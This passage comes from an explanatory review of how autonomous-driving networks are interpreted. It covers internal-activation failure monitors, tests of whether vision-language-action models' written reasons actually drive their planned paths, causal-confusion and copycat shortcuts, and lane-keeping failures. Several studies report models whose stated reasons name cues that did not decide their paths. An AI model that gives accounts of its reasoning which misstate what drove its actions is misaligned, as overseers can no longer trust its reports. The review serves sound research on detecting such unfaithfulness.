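However, these examples are weak evidence about normal driving. The changes to the activations were about 10 and 2.5 times as large as the activations, and the team found them by searching the same scenes it used to demonstrate them. A change that large might slow the car regardless of its direction in activation space, which could be tested by applying changes of the same size in random directions. The simulation also ran a single four-second plan in each case, without letting the model respond to what happened next.

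### Whether internal signals predict failures better

A feature that researchers can't name reliably might still help predict that the car is about to make a mistake. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared warnings based on a network's internal activations with warnings based on information observable from outside it. They tested LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around a car, and VAD, which plans a path.

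For LaneSegNet, the visible information was the map. For VAD, it was the planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion. The scores below are AUC values, which here measure how reliably a monitor rates failures as riskier than successes. A score of 0.5 again means chance.

| Failure | Internal activations | Visible information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: mapped lanes more than 0.5 m off on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
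| VAD: path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: path touches the road boundary when the human driver's does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internal activations predicted failures well, but the visible information predicted them better, and adding the activations to it gave no clear improvement. When Advani and colleagues counted either a large path error or a collision as a failure, VAD's internal activations scored 0.844, while the car's motion, command and planned path together scored 0.900. Comparing the activations with only part of this visible information could easily have led to the opposite conclusion, since the motion and command scored 0.753 and the planned path and command scored 0.815.

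The result for the 2-metre error follows partly from the error's definition, because the planned path is one of the two paths used to define it. The boundary test is fairer, since the monitor with visible information was not given the map that defined a failure. Advani and colleagues also measured whether the path passed within a metre of another road user. The internal activations scored 0.705 and the visible information 0.703, so neither was very useful.

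A probe that seems to detect bad planning may also get its high score mostly by detecting turns. VAD's heading was often wrong in turns but rarely on straight roads, so a monitor given only the driving command scored 0.795 for heading errors. Every monitor was close to chance on sharply curved paths.

The audit covers two models, uses fairly simple probes, and did not test VAD in a closed loop. A more complex monitor might find something useful in the activations. The audit also leaves open whether features can explain a mistake, which is a different task from predicting one.

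In CW-Net's road test with a cyclist, a screen showing only the planner's path, which led to a collision, could have warned the safety driver without any concepts. In the test beside a traffic cone, the planned path would have shown that the car was going to stop but not why, and the concept gave the researchers a possible cause to investigate. The online study could separate the benefit of seeing the path from that of seeing the concepts by showing one group the planned path, another the concepts and a third both, then comparing how well each group predicts what the car will do.

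## Whether a driving model's written reasons name the cues it used

Unlike CW-Net, vision-language-action models write their reasons as ordinary sentences, which can mention anything. The sentence "slowing for the pedestrian" implies that the accompanying path slows the car and that the pedestrian is the reason. Anyone can check the path for slowing, but checking the reason requires an intervention, since the model might have planned to slow anyway, perhaps because the car was already braking.

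### Reasons written by observers

The first driving models to write reasons were trained on reasons written by people who had watched somebody else drive. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, a collection of such reasons for 77 hours of dashcam video. Annotators imagined they were driving instructors and described each action and the reason for it, such as slowing down because a light was red. The team calls these reasons rationalisations because the annotators could not know what the driver was thinking.

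The team trained a network to drive, froze it, and then trained a separate module to explain its driving. In the first version, the module freely chose which parts of the image to use. In the second, it reused the driving network's attention map, and in the third, it was penalized for departing from that map. Judges rated 64.0% of the explanations as correct in the first version, 62.4% in the second and 66.0% in the third. Each version had 250 explanations, so the best and worst differed by only nine correct explanations. The ratings therefore differed little whether or not the explanations were tied to the network's attention.

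### How a reason can be linked to a path

Models differ in whether their words can affect the driving at all:

- Some write the reason afterwards, as the BDD-X module does. It reads the driving network's output, but nothing it writes can change that output.
- Some produce the reason and the path from shared features. Manalu and colleagues note that OmniDrive plans its path without using its written reasoning as an input. The sentence could draw on features of a pedestrian while the path draws on features of the road.
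- Some write the reason first and then use it as an input to the path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models work this way.

Writing the reason first lets the words influence the path but does not ensure that they do. With s for the scene, r for the reason and a for the path, such a model computes

p(r, a | s) = p(r | s) × p(a | r, s).

Because the scene appears in both factors, the model can predict the path from the images and the car's recent motion alone, without using the sentence.

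### How NVIDIA trained Alpamayo's reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's technical paper, describes the family's first model, now called Alpamayo 1. The model turns camera images and recent motion into internal features and writes a reason about 40 word pieces long. A smaller module then uses the stored features of the images, the motion and the reason to produce a six-second path. The newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, was released in August 2026 and combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 2-billion-parameter path module, according to NVIDIA. The studies below tested earlier versions.

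The labelling procedure was stricter than the one for BDD-X. Annotators first watched the two seconds before the driver acted and listed what might influence the decision. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the decision from a fixed list, and wrote a reason using only factors they had already listed, so they could not cite events that happened after the driver acted. They also had to prefer the nearest cause. For example, they would write that a driver third in a queue stopped for the car ahead, not the red light. Large models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the reasons by a similar procedure, with the car's actual path as an input.

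After the model had learned to imitate these examples, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several reasons and paths for each scene and training favours those that score best. One reward came from a large model that graded each reason from 0 to 5 against the reference reason. Another measured consistency between the reason and the path. Rules translated the path into manoeuvres such as "gentle decelerate" and compared them with the behaviour described in the reason. If both speed and steering matched, the reward was 1, and otherwise it was 0. NVIDIA tested combinations of rewards on a small version of the model:

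| Training | Reason grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With reason reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With reason and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With reason, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

With the reason reward alone, the sentences improved but matched the path less well. Anyone reading only the sentences would have thought the model was becoming easier to understand.

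The consistency reward reversed this, but it checks only the action the sentence names. If the path slows, "slowing for the pedestrian" and "slowing for the red light" both get a reward of 1. Only the reason reward checks the cue, by comparing the sentence with the reference, which records what an observer thought had mattered to a human driver.

### Why the reasons name human cues anyway

In the imitation stage, the loss for each example is

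L = −log p(r | s) − log p(a | r, s).

The first term is small when the model's sentence matches what the annotators wrote, and the second is small when its planned path matches what the driver did. Neither term measures whether the cue named in the sentence is the one the model used to plan the path. Suppose the annotators name a pedestrian in 95 of 100 similar clips, but the car's earlier braking is enough to predict its path. The model can then learn to mention a pedestrian in about 95% of such clips while planning the path from the earlier braking alone.

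A model may not need much information about the scene to give a plausible reason. Kim and colleagues took pairs of annotators who had described an action in identical words and scored how similarly they worded their reasons. Reasons for the same clip scored 200.7, and reasons from different videos of the same action scored 136.7. In a broader comparison, randomly paired reasons scored 28.4. Cars stop for a fairly short list of reasons, so a model given only the fact that the car is stopping can often produce an acceptable one.

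Familiar cues in the model's written reasons are therefore weak evidence about the path, for the same reason that a match with human gaze is weak evidence when the model was trained on human gaze.

### Taking the image away

If a driving model is shown a completely black image, any visual cue it gives as a reason cannot have come from that image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, which presents DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about 19,200 frames. They tested 12 vision-language models on clear images, on images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, blur or camera failure, and on completely black images. Another language model graded the answers and explanations out of 100.

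On questions about what the car should do, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clear images, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with black ones. DriveLM, a model trained for driving, fell from 68.7 with clear images to 65.2 with black ones. People were much more affected, with their score on multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour falling from 69.5 with clear images to 54.1 with damaged ones.

The models had information besides the images. Some questions included which camera showed an object and where it was in the frame, which is enough to guess how it was moving. In the source data, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement were "going straight", so Xie and colleagues rebalanced them. When they mentioned the image damage in the question, most models became less accurate, and some replied that they could not tell. This suggests that the models could recognise a bad image but usually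 answered anyway.

At least one model used the images. The largest Qwen2-VL model's accuracy on three-way questions about how objects were moving fell from 60.0% with clear images to 23.5% with black ones, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 59.0% to 59.5%. Some of the unchanged scores are weak evidence that a model ignored the images. GPT-4o got 25.5% of the four-way behaviour questions right with clear images, about what guessing would give, so its score could hardly fall. DriveBench shows that a model can write a convincing driving explanation without seeing the road, but it did not test planned paths.

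In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a model on about 50,000 driving samples, leaving out different inputs. In simulated driving, the version with images and written reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100 for three-second plans, and the version without either scored 92.5. A version with images and reasoning but without the text listing the car's speed, past positions and route scored 79.2. The reasoning added nothing measurable in this test, but the result might differ for longer plans, since past motion is a good guide to where a car will go over such a short time.

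Song and colleagues then mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded past motion and left the images unchanged. The planned manoeuvre changed direction, but in every output the team inspected, the written reason still supported the correct manoeuvre. For example, the reason supported a left turn while the path went right. No real car would produce such contradictory inputs, but the test shows that the path followed a cue the reason did not name.

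### Editing the reason

If a driving model's path depends on its written reason, changing the reason should change the path. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the driving score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. The path may still have changed, however, since two different paths can score equally well.

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasons of several models and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording, since any new text might shift the output slightly. The table gives the average movement, in metres, over 349 driving events. The last row shows the effect of blanking the cameras, with no subtraction.

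| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Rewrite it with a wrong decision | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Negate the decision | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Insert another scene's decision | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on its content, while Alpamayo 1.5's path depended more on the content. Alpamayo's result makes sense if the reason and the images carry overlapping information. Deleting the reason, like masking one of two lane lines, leaves the other source available, whereas changing its content, like shifting one line, makes the two sources conflict.

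Manalu and colleagues stress that even the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 is only 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and they call the coupling weak. That comparison is a little harsh, because one sentence cannot describe the exact curve of a lane, so the path has to depend heavily on the images. It would also be dangerous for a car to act on the sentence "the road is clear" when its cameras show a pedestrian. The edits are also a limited test of cues, because they changed the decision, often together with its cause. Changing "slowing for the pedestrian" to "slowing for the parked van" would test whether the named cue matters by itself.

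In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's path completely unchanged, a more extreme result. They tried this on only one scene, so the average over 349 events is a better guide. Across 13 models, they also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between accuracy on cause-and-effect questions and accuracy of the planned path. A model can therefore be good at one and poor at the other, but the correlation can't show whether a particular model uses its own reasons.

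### Comparing the reason with the path, and removing what it names

Some mismatches between a model's stated reason and its path are visible without editing. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes where a model's reason mentioned moving left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance.

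The test may be unfair to Alpamayo, whose reasons often describe a nudge around an obstacle. The car then returns to its lane, and if the road bends right, a path that nudges left can still end on the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns. A fairer test would measure the path's position relative to the lane as the car passes the obstacle.

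The team also erased the object that each reason named and let the model write a new reason and path. The new reasons never described the erased object as still present, which means the text responds to the scene. But the path did not always change when the reason did. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but it planned nearly the same path.

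If erasing the object named in a model's reason changes the reason but not the path, the object probably had little influence on the path, unless something else in the scene could replace it. If both change, the change in path may still have come directly from the image rather than from the new reason. Researchers could test this by erasing a pedestrian named in the reason while forcing the model to keep its original reason. Suppose erasing the pedestrian moves the path by 2 metres when the model writes a new reason and by 1.5 metres when it keeps the old one. About a quarter of the effect would then depend on the change in wording.

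### The case for training on consistency

Developers argue that written reasons can help determine the planned path if training links the two. In NVIDIA's tests on difficult scenes, a model trained to write reasons had a path error 12% lower than one trained only on paths. In 75 simulated scenarios, it left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for the path-only model. These results show that learning to write reasons helped the model drive, but not that the reasons determine its path, because the training could have improved features the model uses to produce both.

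Manalu and colleagues' results offer some more direct support. They say that Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 share a design, but that only version 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning. Negating the decision moved the path about six times as far in version 1.5 as in version 1, so this training probably made the path more sensitive to the content of the written reason. It did not make the stated and planned directions match more often than in Alpamayo 1, where they matched in 59 of 121 scenes.

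In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement between reason and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An annotator compared 200 pairs of Alpamayo's responses from before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. The team then trained a critic to check each step, including whether the description fits the image, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the path carries out the justification. Using the critic as a reward raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% over training on reason–action agreement. In artificially edited scenes, the resulting model responded 1.6 times as strongly to the changes as an existing leading model. The edited scenes are the better evidence, though the team accepts that a model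 could pass every consistency check and still compute its path in a way its reasons don't describe.

Other developers change when the model reasons or where its training labels come from. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) has the model draft a series of actions, reason about what could go wrong, and correct the draft before it produces a path. Researchers can compare the draft with the corrected version to see what the reasoning changed. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) replaces observers' guesses with records from a rule-based planner, which list the constraints and safety checks that produced each path. If the planner braked for a pedestrian, the training sentence names the pedestrian. The labels are therefore accurate about the planner, but a network trained on them could still learn to produce the sentences and the paths separately, so it would need the same tests.

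## When human-like cues do not show correct reasoning

A driving model's saliency map can highlight a stopped car, and its written explanation can name the car, even when the car hardly affects the planned path. A network may also follow lane lines, as a driver would, but use one that belongs to another lane. Or it may rely on a human-like cue that works on ordinary roads but fails in the rare scenes where a mistake is most dangerous.

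### Causal confusion

Two hypothetical networks learn to brake from recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both reproduce the recorded braking well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on. Once it controls the car, the light stays off because nothing has braked yet, so the network doesn't brake.

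*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses this example to explain how a network can mistake something that accompanies the driver's action for its cause. In the recordings, a pedestrian in the road and a lit brake light often appear together. A saliency map could therefore highlight the pedestrian even if the network braked because of the light.

The brake light is only an illustration, but the team tested the same situation in five simple control tasks. In three Atari games, they printed the player's previous action as a small number on the screen. In the other two, they added the previous action to the network's inputs. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of networks without it, and some never matched it. In Pong, the network given the number predicted new demonstrations better but played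 worse.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another team's results from a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not. But when the two networks drove, the first covered about half the distance of the second and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

To fix this, they searched for the right cues by trial. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, let it play with different subsets, and favoured those that earned higher scores. In Pong, it then played as well as a comparable network that had never seen the number. It kept the inputs that described the ball and paddles and dropped those that described the number. This is good evidence about cues because it comes from playing the game. However, the method needs inputs that each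 describe a separate thing, and the team had not yet tried it on realistic driving.

### Copying the last action

A network that receives several past frames can often infer the driver's last action and repeat it, even without a dashboard light that reveals the action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In a related failure, the inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

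Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames per second, and the driver presses or releases the brake four times. A network that repeats the driver's action from the previous frame is right in 596 of the 600 frames, or 99.3%. It is wrong in the four frames where the driver responded to something, such as a red light. If this network takes over driving while the brake is off, it never brakes.

Those four frames may still train the network to detect red lights, so a map might highlight the lights even though nearly every output comes from copying. Recording more of the same driving would not help much, because the proportion of such frames would stay the same.

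The 2020 paper's remedy worked well in six simulated control tasks, but it did not significantly improve results when the network had to work from images. Researchers also disagree about the cause of the problem. Some attribute it to the network's own errors, which lead it into situations the recordings don't cover. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this family of problems a constant hazard, whichever explanation is right, and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

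### Relying on the car's own motion

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, measured how well a planner can score without seeing the road on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Their small network, Ego-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading information and a route command such as "turn left". They compared it with full planners, including VAD, and altered VAD's inputs. The table shows averages over plans of one, two and three seconds.

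| Planner | Distance from the human's path | Paths that hit the road's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no images | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 3.71% |
| VAD, given half the true speed | 3.19 m | 2.83% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |

With blank images, VAD could not detect lanes or vehicles at all, but its paths were only about 9 centimetres further from the human's. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing the car's current motion is usually right. The road-edge measure that Li and colleagues introduced shows more clearly what the images contribute.

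VAD's sensitivity to speed is not a fault in itself. A planner that receives half the true speed should plan a shorter path, and a driver with a faulty speedometer could make a similar mistake. But VAD's performance dropped worryingly little when it couldn't see the road. Drivers can also check the speedometer against optic flow, whereas *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that vision-language models mostly accepted a false speed for the car, even when given five frames that might have revealed the error.

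These open-loop results may not carry over to closed-loop driving. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) degraded or removed the images given to one vision-language-action model. They found that the model's dependence on the images differed between recorded drives and a closed-loop simulator.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested whether Alpamayo 1.5 acts on what it detects. They placed a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead in a simulated lane and compared each scene with the same scene without it. A probe of the model's visual features distinguished the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.998), but 58.1% of the planned paths still ran into the obstacle.

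The model's written reasons were also a poor guide to what it planned to do. When the team turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead, the share of reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the model planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres.

The model could plan a stop. When Cercola and colleagues gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position and pushed it to stop short, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. The remaining collisions all occurred at 8 metres, where there was too little room to stop.

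In a separate test on real recordings, removing the car's past motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. That ratio probably overstates how much the model relies on past motion over the cameras, because removing past motion also deprives the model of the car's current speed. The cameras mattered relatively more for the path's sideways position. A model can therefore use its view of the road much as a driver does for steering, but not for braking.

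### Steering at the target point

Many networks that drive in the CARLA simulator receive target points, positions along the intended route that are about 30 metres apart on average. The driver in the training data always passes through them. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that networks learn to steer straight at the nearest target point.

Aiming at the next target point helps when a car has drifted and the point is close, because it brings the car back to the lane centre. Networks given target points completed 84% of their routes on average, compared with 56% for networks given only commands such as "turn right". But if the next point lies beyond a bend, the network may cut across the bend into the opposing lane. In one such case, the network's own map of the road was quite accurate, so someone inspecting it would have rightly concluded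 that the network had detected the road, but the planned path did not follow it.

Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the bias came from a step that averages features over the whole scene and so discards their positions. Replacing that step cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that the bias persists even with stronger scene features. When the target point was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, their network steered aggressively towards the point and ignored hazards.

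They attribute this to a single point leaving much of the route unspecified, and to the network receiving it too late in its calculation to combine it properly with the scene. Supplying the point alongside the scene features, and then using three points instead of one, raised the driving score on long routes from 34 to 42 out of 100. But the car also strayed from its route more often, because it no longer took the shortcut of steering back towards the points, which had helped keep it on course.

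KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open training recipe published in November, tries to prevent both this bias and the copycat problem by changing the order in which the network receives its inputs:

1. The network first learns to detect the road and other vehicles from camera images.
2. It then learns to plan a path, with the car's speed as an extra input but no target points.
3. Finally, it receives up to three target points. Training drops each one with a probability of 91%, so in 0.91³ = 75% of examples there are none and the planner must rely on the scene.

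This order worked better than supplying target points from the start, given the same amount of computing. The protection against copying is weaker, because the planner has the car's speed as soon as it starts learning to plan. Researchers could test how much the finished network relies on either input by moving a target point off the road, or supplying a false speed, and measuring the change in the path.

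### Following the wrong line

Lane-keeping systems in production cars detect lane lines with a camera and steer to stay between them. A person would use the same cue, but these systems still fail, so using a human-like cue is not enough for correct reasoning.

*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 280 hours of driving in more than 60 car models. On gently curving roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the lane centre. On a white road with white lines, one car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left as a large truck passed on that side.

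Where lines disappeared at ramps and merges, some systems tracked the correct lane, while others detected a different line and veered far off course. A driver can usually discount a misleading line because the opposite line, the traffic and the layout of the junction show where the lane goes. At least one production car, a Ford Mach-E, may do something similar. It stayed centred where the road divided, and the team suspects it followed the left line, which did not change.

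Volvo Cars' *Lane Keeping Aid limitations* warns drivers that sharp edges, or lines other than the lane's own markings, can stop the system from assisting properly. A saliency map would be little help in spotting such a mistake, because it would highlight a painted line, as most people would expect, and the viewer would have to notice that it was the wrong one.

A fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 may be an example. A Tesla using Autopilot moved left into the paved area between the highway and an exit, then hit a barrier at about 71 mph. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, attributes the steering to "system limitations". According to The Almanac, faded paint may have sent the car off course, but investigators could not confirm this because the crash had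 badly damaged the car's computer and they had no video from it.

Failure counts don't show how often driving systems misread lane lines. In heavy-traffic tests, AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, recorded inadequate lane centring every 11.3 miles on average, but weak steering or bad planning can also cause poor centring.

### Right only in ordinary scenes

Alpamayo 1.5 looked much safer in recorded driving than in the simulated tests. In real scenes with a stationary object near the car's path, only 2.5% of its planned paths touched the object. Most were vehicles parked at the kerb, and the car did not need to brake for them. Human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle in their own lane at speed, so recordings contain few such cases, and a planner can score well on average without handling them.

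In closed-loop tests, Cercola and colleagues made the car ahead stop. In the 24 scenes where Alpamayo had to brake to avoid it, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with its normal driving, but still hit the stopped car in 13. The model was using the right cue but slowed too little. It would have passed an intervention test that checked only whether its plan changed.

A planner can also avoid collisions without responding to anyone. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested six planners on real images edited to remove a pedestrian or to look like night. One planner, DiffusionDrive, typically planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had. Such a planner may never reach the pedestrian, so a collision score would make it look careful.

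In 787 cases, a planner that couldn't see the pedestrian would have come within a metre of them. The team counted a response as avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the path by at least 0.5 metres on average and added at least 0.5 metres of clearance. Only 15 cases (1.9%) qualified.

Many of these cases were somewhat artificial because the recorded car was often stationary, so the team gave the planners a speed of 4 or 8 metres per second instead. However, the success rate was about the same at the recorded speeds, at one in 53 cases. For every planner, the night edit moved the path further on average than removing the pedestrian did. Yang and colleagues treat lighting as irrelevant. That is a little strict, since people reasonably drive more slowly at night, but darkness should not usually matter more than a person in the way.

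### Sound cues that people would not use

A network can also be right when it uses cues that don't match human intuition. Nguyen and colleagues' network drove best when it combined cameras with laser scanning and radar, neither of which a human driver has. A map showing that the network used a radar echo would not resemble human gaze, but the echo could be a good reason to brake.

The car's own speed is a sound cue too, when a planner combines it with the distance to an obstacle. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs

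10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres

to stop from 10 metres per second, and 50 metres from 20 metres per second. A planner that ignored its speed would be dangerous. Alpamayo's fault was that its plan responded so little to the obstacle.

On a country road without markings, a row of bushes may show where the road bends before the road surface comes into view, even though highlighted bushes might look like a mistake on a saliency map. Parked cars can likewise mark the edge of a street.

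Whether a cue stays useful when the network takes over from the human driver depends on why it predicts the right action. Bushes stay useful because they line the road whatever the car does, but the brake light does not, because it depends on what the driver has just done. A cue that is independent of the car's actions can still fail, as grass did for Pomerleau's Humvee at the bridge. To test how heavily a network depends on bushes, researchers could remove them from the image and leave the road edge visible. If the network stays on the road, the bushes were one cue among several. If it drives off, it depends on them too heavily, even though they are usually reliable.

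### Why human-like cues are still worth having

Road authorities paint lane lines and put up signs for drivers, and they have reasons to keep them consistent and visible. A network that uses the same cues as human drivers therefore relies on things that people try to keep reliable, whereas nobody maintains roadside banners to guide a driving network.

Familiar cues also make failures easier to anticipate. Wang and colleagues found that faded lines, low contrast between the lines and the road, and sharp bends were the main individual factors in lane-keeping failures. A driver can see all of these ahead and take the wheel sooner, but couldn't do so if the car relied on pixel-level distortions.

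Networks that use human-like cues are also easier to supervise. Engineers can move a lane line or erase a pedestrian and know roughly what the car should do, but they may not know what should happen when an unnamed feature changes. This is partly why Motzkus and Bernhard describe their features in human terms. CW-Net's named concepts helped in a similar way in the cyclist and cone tests.

These benefits are limited because a system can use the same cues as human drivers and still drive differently. In Wang and colleagues' data, skilled drivers tended to keep towards the inside of a bend, while lane-keeping systems drifted towards the outside, and drifted further in sharper bends. In one sharp left bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 ended up 1.2 metres too far to the right, perhaps because of safety limits on its steering. Even a passenger who knew that the car followed lane lines would have been surprised.

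Predictability also helps only if the driver is paying attention. According to ABC7 News, the Tesla in the Mountain View crash had steered towards the same spot on earlier trips, and the driver had taken control to stay in the lane. The NTSB attributes his failure to respond on the day of the crash to overreliance on Autopilot and likely distraction by a phone game.

### How much a match should raise confidence

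How much we can learn from a match depends on how often a network with bad reasoning would match too. Suppose a driving network is equally likely to be sound or to depend on a shortcut. Suppose also that saliency maps match human cues in 90% of sound networks and 60% of shortcut networks. The chance that a network with a matching map is sound is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

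Now suppose researchers run an intervention test instead, moving the lane lines and checking that the steering follows them by the right amount. If 90% of sound networks and 10% of shortcut networks pass, the chance that a network that passes is sound is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%.

Both tests accept 90% of sound networks. The intervention is more informative only because it rejects more of the shortcut networks.

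The result also depends on how likely the network was to be sound before testing. If only one network in five is sound, a matching map raises the chance from 20% to 27%, while passing the intervention test raises it from 20% to 69%. Checking more maps may not help much. Three independent matches would raise a 50% chance to 77%, but if a network's map highlights lane lines on one motorway, it will probably do the same on the next, whatever determines the steering.

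The calculation also assumes that most sound networks use human-like cues. If only half of the sound networks had matching maps, because the rest used bushes or radar, a match would lower the chance that a network was sound from 50% to 45%, and a mismatch would raise it to 56%.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement with human cues is good evidence when a network that relied on something else would be unlikely to show it. Several conditions make this more likely:

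- The scene separates the human cue from the alternatives. On a straight road, the lane lines, the grass and the car's current direction all favour going straight. At a bridge where the grass ends, or behind a car that suddenly stops, they call for different actions.
- The explanation covers everything that could decide the output. This includes later steering layers, which some saliency maps ignore, and inputs such as speed and target points, which an image map can't show.
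- Training did not reward the agreement, unlike training on gaze maps or annotators' reasons.
- The response has the right size and timing as well as the right direction. Braking for a stopped car is not enough if the car still hits it.
- The test scenes resemble the places where the car will drive. When Yang and colleagues compared places where traffic keeps right with places where it keeps left, their verdicts on how planners respond to lighting carried over, but their verdicts on how planners respond to hazards did not.

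Researchers can check how demanding a test is by running it on networks they know to be flawed. They could train 100 networks with a planted shortcut, such as a roadside marker that always predicts the next turn, and confirm that each one steers wrongly when the marker moves. If 60 of them still produce maps that match the cues human drivers use, a matching map from an unfamiliar network is weak evidence that it reasons correctly.
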